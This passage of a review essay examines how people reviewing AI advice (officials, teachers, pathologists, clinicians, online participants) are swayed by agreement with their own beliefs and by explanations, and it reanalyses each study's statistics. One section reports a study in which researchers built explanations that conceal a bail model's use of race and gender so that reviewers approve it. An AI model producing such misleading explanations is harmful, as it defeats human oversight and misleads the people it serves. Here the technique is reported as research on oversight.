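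A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. If the scandal had made officials distrust algorithms, those who didn't know that public bodies used them should have been less distrustful. Among the 498 officials who didn't know, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. Assuming that these officials were evenly divided between the two sources, the rates for the other officials were roughly 4% and 8.5%. The wider gap among the other officials is consistent with the scandal causing distrust, but the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

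That check concerns only distrust of algorithms, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no similar check for the ethnic reversal. The reversal was about the same size whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants, so any effect of the scandal on it must have come from general caution about discrimination. Civil servants may instead have given the answer that looked fair, especially since a government-owned body ran the survey panel. They may also differ from the public in training or outlook, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among officials too. Surveying citizens and officials at the same time, well after the scandal, would help to separate these explanations.

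Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see the scandal itself as an example of selective adherence. Human review did fail to stop a discriminatory algorithm, but without a comparison with claims from families of Dutch origin, we can't tell whether officials deferred selectively or accepted whatever the algorithm flagged.

### Teachers and wrong grades

Teachers' descriptions of their own attitudes resemble selective adherence. *Confirmation bias and trust* (Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that science teachers were reluctant to accept AI recommendations that contradicted what they knew about their students. They also expected an AI to be absolutely correct, even when grading open-ended answers that may have no single right grade. This evidence consists of teachers' opinions, not a randomised comparison of decisions.

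Explanations seem to have helped teachers more than the police. *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022) found that explaining how an AI grader reaches its decisions reduced teachers' concerns and increased their trust. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025), a study of 41 chemistry teachers, found that understanding, trust and acceptance of recommendations rose together. But a teacher who accepts more recommendations isn't necessarily better at telling good ones from bad.

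Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct grading mistakes. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or from an AI. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the work as right or wrong. Some teachers saw a checklist showing that the work deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw one showing that it deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the table shows how far these were from the correct grade on average.

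| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, harsh grades led to an error 0.30 points (22%) larger when they were labelled as an AI's than when they were labelled as a colleague's. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. Coincidence can't explain the result for harsh grades, because only the label differed. The result is evidence that teachers defer more to a machine than to a colleague, but only when the suggested grade is too harsh.

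The experiment doesn't test selective adherence directly, since Goulas and colleagues didn't vary whether the grade agreed with a teacher's own judgment. Their nearest measure was how leniently each teacher had graded earlier exercises, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with it. The researchers suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent, and attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades. Teachers also gave those ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done.

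The low ratings show that stated attitudes can predict behaviour poorly. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

### Is resistance good oversight?

Selten and colleagues find their results partly reassuring, because officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can overrule a faulty AI. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are also encouraged that participants didn't defer automatically. Both teams recognise the danger that reviewers will accept errors they share with the AI and reject corrections they need. Their experiments can't show whether this danger outweighs the benefit, because neither the escape-route decisions nor the dismissal decisions had a correct answer.

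Much depends on whether the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a police officer accepts a share a of the recommendations that agree with her own judgment and a share d of those that don't, and considers nothing else. Then

discrimination = (a − d) × [P(agree | AI right) − P(agree | AI wrong)]

Suppose she accepts every recommendation that agrees with her and 20% of the rest, and her judgment matches 80% of the AI's right recommendations but only 30% of its wrong ones. She then accepts 84% of the right recommendations and 44% of the wrong ones, so her discrimination is 40 points and her resistance catches errors. Now suppose developers trained the AI on the past decisions of officers like her, so that her judgment also matches 80% of its wrong recommendations. She still rejects about one recommendation in six, which may look like careful review, but her discrimination is zero.

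Her resistance leads to mistakes even in the first case. When the AI is right and she is wrong, she refuses the correction 80% of the time. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and there are only two options, she ends up with the right one 81% of the time, while a colleague who accepts all of the AI's advice ends up with it 90% of the time. The colleague doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, however, and would catch none of the AI's errors if it got worse. Which of them is the better overseer depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether the officer tends to be wrong in the same cases. Studies of psychologists and pathologists come closer to measuring this, because their cases more often have a known answer.

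## Clinical studies of AI advice and explanations

Researchers don't always check whether clinicians who agree with an AI are right, even when the case has a known answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases with a mock AI's recommendations on assessment and triage (deciding who needs what care, and how soon). Participants put more trust in recommendations that matched their own first diagnosis, and were more inclined to accept them. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

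According to Rosbach and colleagues, acceptance was measured by how likely participants said they were to accept the advice. Someone who has just diagnosed depression will say she would accept a recommendation based on depression, so her acceptance could mean only that the advice happened to match her own diagnosis. The higher trust could be reasonable, as in the engineer's case. The experts' scepticism could also be reasonable if they were right more often, but claiming expertise doesn't establish that they were.

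### Counting tumour cells

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, a test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts, about half of them with more than 15 years' experience, make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with coloured dots on the cells it had detected and its example of a typical tumour cell. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred before it ended, though late answers still counted. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

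The main analysis covered cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final one was more than five points off. The further the AI was from an expert's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI, with a coefficient of 0.61. In other words, a gap of 10 points between expert and AI typically shrank to about 6. (As printed, the formula would give a negative number for this pattern, so one of its subtractions is presumably reversed.)

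An expert who ignored the AI and repeated her first estimate would score 1 on this measure, and one who adopted the AI's estimate would score 0. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI would have a coefficient of exactly 0.61. If she first said 40% and the AI said 50%, she would end up at about 44%, six points from the AI. If the AI said 70%, she would end up at about 52%, 18 points away. She would finish closer to the AI when it was closer to begin with, even though she gave it the same weight both times. The observed coefficient was about as large for final estimates that were nearly correct (0.52) as for those that were badly wrong (0.49), so the pattern isn't limited to shared mistakes.

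Rosbach and colleagues ran a second analysis to address the problem of fixed weights. They estimated the weight experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's, separately for cases where the two were close and cases where they were far apart. The table shows these weights, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI within 15 points (78 estimates) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
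| AI more than 15 points away (139 estimates) | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

They conclude that the experts gave more weight to an AI that agreed with them. But the difference in the last column is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to determine by regression which one someone followed. The rows also contain different kinds of cases, since only the top row is restricted to those where the AI erred in the same direction as the expert.

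Neither analysis rules out agreement by coincidence, because nobody estimated the images twice without AI, and ordinary variation between repeated estimates can look like reliance. The study's other measure of reliance divides the change in an expert's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining gap between her estimate and the AI's. An expert who ignores the AI but estimates 40% the first time and 45% the second scores 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.50 if the AI's estimate was 50%, and 5 / (5 + 25) = 0.17 if it was 70%. The real scores were 0.55 when the AI's estimate was close to the expert's and 0.49 when it was not, a much smaller difference than this artefact can produce.

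The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own first estimate (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24). But some images are easier, and experts will tend both to agree with the AI and to feel confident on those. The experts had also rated their confidence in the first round, so comparing the two rounds could have shown whether agreement raised it.

Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but the coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, while the measure of reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. They suggest that people under time pressure rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so that automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias. But the two measures largely capture the same change. A coefficient of 0.65 means moving 35% of the way to the AI, and 0.56 means moving 44%, so anything that makes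 people rely on the AI more will lower the coefficient. The rise in reliance was statistically significant, but the fall in the coefficient is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests that hurried pathologists rely more on AI, but provides little evidence about whether agreement matters less to them.

### When clinician and AI make the same mistake

Rosenbacke studied false confirmation more directly. Eleven physicians thought aloud while diagnosing recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with an explanation as well. They made 330 diagnoses. False confirmation accounted for more than two thirds of errors. Rosbach and colleagues report that hardly any of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it.

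The two-thirds figure mostly depends on how often the physicians and the AI make the same mistake, so it does not measure the AI's influence. Suppose that physicians working alone make 30 errors, and that the AI makes the same mistake in 20 of those cases. If the physicians never look at the AI's output, all 30 errors remain, and 20 of them, or two-thirds, count as false confirmation.

In the melanoma study, for example, clinicians made 413 wrong final diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice and explanations. Based on the counts that Wies and colleagues give, these errors break down as follows.

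| | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician refused the AI's correct diagnosis (true conflict) | 160 | 39% |
| Clinician kept a wrong diagnosis that the AI shared (false confirmation) | 131 | 32% |
| Clinician gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one (false conflict) | 64 | 15% |
| Clinician gave up a right diagnosis that the AI shared | 58 | 14% |

Before seeing advice, the clinicians made 509 errors, and the AI made the same error in 150 of those cases (29%). If the clinicians had ignored the AI and repeated their first answers, false confirmation would have made up 29% of errors instead of 32%. False confirmation was a large category mainly because the AI failed to correct those mistakes, and little suggests that it caused them. The AI did cause some errors of the third kind. The clinicians corrected 218 of their first errors and made 122 new ones, though some of these changes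 would have happened without advice.

The physicians' comments as they worked through cases in the ear-infection study are more informative than the share of errors. Rosenbacke found that they stopped looking for further information once the AI had confirmed a wrong diagnosis, and that they seemed to trust it blindly whether or not it gave an explanation. If they would otherwise have kept looking, they lost a chance to find the mistake because the AI agreed with them. The study had no group that thought aloud over the same cases without AI, so it can't show how many physicians would have stopped looking anyway.

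*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial with a language model that includes the kind of comparison these studies lack. In the trial, 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses with brief reasons. The doctor could see the suggestions in a random selection of consultations, and in the others the system only recorded them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

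When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and 38.8% of those with hidden ones, after statistical adjustment. So about 39 of every 56 matches would probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 points may be the AI's influence, but the trial was small and the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The clearer result is that the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of the others. (One of the authors' affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.)

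The high rate of coincidental matches isn't surprising, because the cases were hard and the AI had only the conversation to work from. A doctor who suspects one disease asks mostly about that disease, so the AI then gets mostly information about it too. This is a subtler form of the copying in the truck example, since the doctor's belief influences the AI through her choice of questions. The trial can't separate the effects of the AI's diagnoses and its reasons, because the doctors always saw both. It also didn't record what the doctors believed before the suggestions began to appear early in the consultation.

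### What explanations add

Wysocki and colleagues (2023) ran the clinical experiment (summarised by Rosbach and colleagues) that comes closest to testing confirming explanations. Health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19, and an AI gave a prediction with an explanation. The professionals used explanations that fitted their initial decision to justify it, and kept that decision when an explanation contradicted it. If that is right, the explanations may have had little effect on who was admitted. They could still have done some harm, since a wrong decision looks better founded to the next doctor who reads the notes if a computer's reasons are attached.

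In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient measurements that had influenced it most. The AI's suggestion alone shifted the amount of fluid by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without advice, compared with 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient with or without the explanation, so they can't have studied the explanations for long.

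Several doctors commented that the measurements in the explanations made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma here, because an AI may be useful for finding patterns that doctors don't, but doctors may then find its reasons unconvincing. The average result is hard to interpret for confirming explanations, because the experiment didn't separate reasons that fitted a doctor's expectations from reasons that seemed odd. The first kind might have drawn doctors towards the AI's dose while the second pushed them away, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment also couldn't measure discrimination, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

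Explanations did help in a study of insulin dosing for people with diabetes, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). Doctors who saw only the AI's recommended dose did little better than those without AI, but adding reasonable explanations significantly improved accuracy. The results may differ from those of the sepsis study because the developers had asked clinicians to assess the explanations and had refined them. This process probably made the explanations both more correct and more familiar to doctors, so the study can't show which quality helped.

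In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but for some participants it was labeled as coming from an AI. When the advice was wrong, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis about half the time and the other physicians about 62% of the time. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, even though radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it.

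Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases in which they received wrong advice, and they describe this group as susceptible. Another 28% diagnosed both correctly. But each radiologist received wrong advice on only two cases, and if they all had the same 50% risk of error on each, chance alone would lead about a quarter to err twice and a quarter not at all. These figures are therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are generally more gullible than others. We also cannot tell how many of the errors were due to the advice, because nobody diagnosed the cases without it. The participants saw the advice together with the X-ray, so the advice may have created their first impression instead of confirming it.

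The second experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), added explanations in the form of marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. These improved the accuracy of physicians who weren't radiologists by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance. All the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted whatever had a mark on it would have scored as well as one who examined the marked area and recognised the disease. The first experiment included wrong advice but no explanations, so neither experiment shows how physicians respond when wrong advice comes with a convincing mark on a healthy patch of lung.

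In a skin disease study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive.

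### When clinicians would read an explanation

In most of these experiments, the explanation was already on the screen. Interviews can reveal whether clinicians would look at it in their ordinary work and what they would look for.

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. One provider said they might click on the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk but the patient seemed to them more like moderate or low risk. If the prediction matched their own impression, they said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation."

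A clinician with this habit would never see the explanation in a case of false confirmation. In the melanoma study, clinicians with the habit would have left the explanations for 150 of the AI's 296 wrong diagnoses unread, however obvious the flaw in the AI's reasoning. It also wouldn't matter whether the explanations were confirming, because the clinicians would have stopped at the AI's answer.

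That was one person's view. Others in the same study had a reason to read explanations even when they agreed with the prediction, since they wanted to know what to do about the risk. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from being unable to get around, he would deal with that first. A clinician who reads an explanation to choose a treatment may also notice that it cites something untrue of the patient.

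In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units discussed a system that predicts when a patient is about to deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. A senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Twelve of the 14 participants said in some form that they trust a system more when it matches their own way of thinking. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that senior clinicians, much like the HIV clinician, may turn to explanations mainly when the AI's output surprises them.

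"Ground truth" usually means the correct answer against which researchers score a prediction, but the doctor used it to mean an existing belief. An experienced doctor's beliefs will often be correct, and an explanation that contradicts basic physiology probably deserves suspicion. Every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews can't show whether an explanation that fit participants' beliefs would have led any of them to accept a false alert. Some participants did not give explanations much weight. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't great, and then find out for herself what was wrong with the patient.

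In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 interviewees worried that an AI would be wrong but sound confident. A consultant surgeon said he can usually detect a junior doctor's mistake from a skipped examination or an uncertain voice. An AI gives no such clues, and he feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question it. This worry is about clinicians deferring to an AI they doubt, whereas the interviews with HIV and intensive-care staff point to the risk that clinicians have no doubts to begin with.

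But people's accounts of their own habits may be inaccurate. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who said the explanations were more useful followed the AI's explained advice no more closely than other doctors did, and the radiologists who rated AI advice as worse followed it just as often. A hospital could check the HIV clinician's account by having its software record when people open an explanation, then comparing how often they do so when the AI agrees with their first judgment and when it doesn't.

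### Mixed results and a pilot with nurses

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen tested whether explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice, which is the intended effect of explanations.

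We would expect such a mixture if explanations often make people accept more advice without judging it any better. Accuracy would then rise when the AI is better than the clinician and fall when it is worse. Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about trust, and recommend that researchers try to match it to the AI's reliability instead of trying to increase it. They also note that only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, so it is often unclear why an explanation helped or failed.

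These studies did not commonly examine whether an explanation fitted what the clinician already believed. They also provide little evidence about daily practice, since only two took place in real clinical settings and only three used language models. The review cites two hospital trials in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment, and patients did no better as a result. It also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. In these trials, the clinicians' main problem may have been that they rejected good advice.

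The nurses in a more recent experiment had the opposite problem. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 right ones (84%), a difference of about 34 percentage points. Their decisions were correct 66% of the time, compared with 52% for rejecting every recommendation.

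They accepted this many wrong recommendations even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. By the end they had seen it fail more often than it succeeded. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in correct ones, so they sensed a difference. This resembles the students who seemed to notice flaws in arguments with believable conclusions but accepted them anyway. Choudhury and colleagues caution that the averages don't show that any individual recognised an error before accepting it. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust was wider among people with more than ten years' experience and narrower in cases that participants found difficult.

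Fifty per cent may be higher than the rate in ordinary practice, because diagnosis isn't most nurses' main job, the researchers didn't verify anyone's credentials, and half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judged skin images and relied relatively little on the AI. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, so they were more likely to have a firm opinion to weigh against the AI's.

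The experiment didn't ask the nurses for their own diagnoses, so the 374 acceptances could include cases where the nurse had already made the same mistake, cases where the nurse abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI, and cases where the nurse had no opinion and accepted the AI's. Only the first kind would be false confirmation. Having other nurses diagnose the same patients without AI would show how common each wrong diagnosis is to begin with, as hiding the suggestions did for the Spanish doctors.

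## Experiments that change the explanation and keep the answer

To find out what an explanation adds to an AI's advice, experimenters have to keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. A few researchers have compared explanations that fit people's beliefs with explanations that don't. More have varied only whether people see an explanation, or what kind they see.

### Leaving out what the reviewer objects to

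Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicts which defendants will flee or reoffend if a judge releases them on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. Their model used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

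They also generated three explanations of the model, each a list of if-then rules. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either one of these or the model's real rules, and asked them whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
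| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each explanation's rules gave the same prediction as the model for at least 97% of defendants. Two of the explanations could do this without using race or gender because other facts in the records are correlated with both. In the extreme case, if two facts always have the same value, a model that uses one and a rule that uses the other will make identical predictions. An explanation can therefore match all of a model's answers and still be wrong about which facts the model used.

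The groups had only about ten students each, so 9.1% and 10% each represent one student. The gap between the first two rows and the last two is still too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be. The experiment shows that people reject a model when they see it using something they object to, but it provides little evidence that adding the reasons they expect increases approval. The students' written comments were also mostly about race and gender.

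The students all judged the same bad model, rather than individual answers, so the experiment can't measure whether they could tell good models from bad ones. Students whose explanation didn't mention race had some reason to think the model ignored it, although the instructions warned that the explanations were only correlational. Six other students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one of the six would have deployed it.

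### Learning more from reasons that fit

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, recorded what people believed before and after they saw explanations. In one of their two experiments, 153 professionals from the German property industry estimated how much a flat's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters each added to the asking price per square metre. They then priced eight flats. Some had no help, some saw an AI's predicted price, and some saw both the prediction and how many euros each feature had added to it or taken off. Afterwards, they all estimated the features' effects again.

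Experts who saw only the predicted prices changed these estimates by €165 on average, about the same as those who had no help (€166). Those who saw explanations changed them by €299. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it pointed in the same direction as the expert's first estimate, for example if both had the balcony raising the price. About half of the explanations were confirming. For every extra €100 in the AI's figure for a feature, the expert's final figure was about €47 higher if the explanation was confirming and €30 higher if it wasn't. These amounts were €45 and €15 for beliefs that experts held confidently, and €45 and €34 for less confident beliefs, where the difference could be chance.

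Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, they argue, a Bayesian would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fits what they already believe. But a Bayesian who is unsure how reliable the AI is would give more weight to an explanation that fits, as in the engineer's case, and the difference should be larger when they are more confident in their belief.

The experts were also not randomly assigned to have their beliefs confirmed. Those with confirmed beliefs already agreed with the AI about the direction of a feature's effect on price, and they may have differed from the others in knowledge. Memory could also make confirmed beliefs look more responsive than they were. An expert who remembers saying that a balcony adds to the price, but not by how much, will probably give a second figure in the same direction. Repeating the calculation for the experts who saw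 no explanation would show how much memory matters.

The new beliefs carried over to another market. The explanations had concerned flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where a low share of Green voters reduced the predicted price. The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without help. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, while those who had seen only predictions gave €5,141. An AI's explanations may therefore later fit an overseer's beliefs partly because she learned those beliefs from the AI.

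### A fitting reason for rejecting the answer

In the other experiment by Bauer and colleagues, 607 online participants decided whether to lend money to strangers who might not pay it back. They saw ten personal traits of each borrower. In the middle stage, an AI predicted whether the borrower would repay, and about half of the participants also saw coloured bars showing how strongly each trait counted for or against repayment.

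The explanations made people's decisions worse. Before they had the AI's help, both groups made the right decision about 60% of the time. With it, the group that saw only predictions reached 63%, while the group that also saw explanations fell to 57.5%. Most of the decline came from a reason that participants already believed. They had been less willing from the start to invest with very competitive borrowers, and the explanations presented competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment. Sometimes the AI still predicted, based on all ten traits, that a very competitive borrower would repay. Participants who saw the explanation overruled 46.5% of these predictions, compared with 21.2% among those who didn't. The published accuracy figures imply that nearly all the overruled predictions were right.

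These participants accepted a reason that fitted their belief and used it to reject the AI's answer. Confirming explanations therefore don't always raise the acceptance rate, at least when they list points on both sides. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in an earlier working paper also called *Expl(AI)ned*, report that people overruled 27.8% of all explained predictions and 22.6% of unexplained ones. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so both groups would have done better by always following it.

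Once the AI was gone, people who had seen explanations kept giving competitiveness extra weight. But they also went back to relying on agreeableness, the trait they had favoured at the start, even though the explanations had shown that it hardly mattered. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias too. Competitiveness also had the longest bars, though, and people may learn more from long bars than from short ones.

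These results are early, and both studies used explanations made of rules or numerical scores for each feature. Language models instead write fluent arguments, and most experiments on those arguments have compared right and wrong answers without measuring what readers already believed.

### Adding an argument to right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right. That experiment used older kinds of AI system, and Palod and colleagues asked whether text produced by language models has the same effect.

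Researchers randomly divided high school graduates into five groups of 25. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each saw the answers with one addition: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

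The researchers report what share of the right answers people accepted and what share of the accepted answers were right. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the acceptance rate for wrong answers:

wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (share of accepted answers that were wrong ÷ share that were right)

For the argument in favour, this is 75% × (43.8 ÷ 56.2) ≈ 58%. The table gives the results for all five groups. (Rates that the paper states directly differ from these by less than two points.)

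| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the model's reasoning and the argument in favour are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The argument in favour raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, so discrimination between them roughly doubled. Discrimination was as good with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against. People's overall rate of acceptance differed between those two, so the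 better choice depends on whether approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

People accepted more wrong answers when shown an argument in favour than when shown none, and accepted the fewest when shown arguments on both sides, an approach researchers have also tried in oversight experiments. But each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so even the largest improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones, from 8 points to 21, could easily be chance.

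Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted 87% of the answers when they found it helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, against 67%). Satisfying explanations may have led people to accept wrong answers, but participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may instead have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

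The experiment can't show much about explanations that confirm existing beliefs. Palod and colleagues chose problems that were too hard for most participants, because people who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation. Only participants who said they immediately knew the answer had to state it before seeing the AI's. The others may have had no belief for an explanation to confirm.

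### More persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 320 online participants easier questions, such as whether a student had passed a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Three of the four groups also read a short explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

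People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate. Stronger wording didn't increase their reliance further. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The lack of a gain in accuracy doesn't show this by itself, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small gain. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy should rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

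Text explanations had a more worrying effect on people with no experience of AI in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's. This group switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 76.7% of the time, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one almost as often (73.3%). Because these people changed their first answer after seeing an explanation that contradicted it, the results are about false conflict rather than false confirmation.

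Other experiments found no significant effect on acceptance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation didn't significantly change how often people followed an AI's advice, either overall or when the advice was wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations didn't significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Several said that explanations made them more willing to act on advice. The researchers infer that people took the explanation as reassurance instead of evaluating it. If so, an explanation could weaken review without changing the acceptance rate, by drawing attention away from the evidence.

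### Sorting the effect by what people believed first

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft from Peking and Wuhan universities by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to testing fit. In it, 257 medical students each judged 15 cases, dividing 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses before and after seeing a language model's advice. The AI was right about 73% of the time, and in a random half of the design its advice included clinical reasons.

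When the AI was right, explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. The researchers also divided the cases by whether the student's first diagnosis was right. The last column of the table shows the explanation's effect in log-odds, which is approximate because it is calculated from averages.

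| First diagnosis and AI's advice | Correct diagnosis, no explanation | Correct diagnosis, with explanation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right, AI right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.2 |
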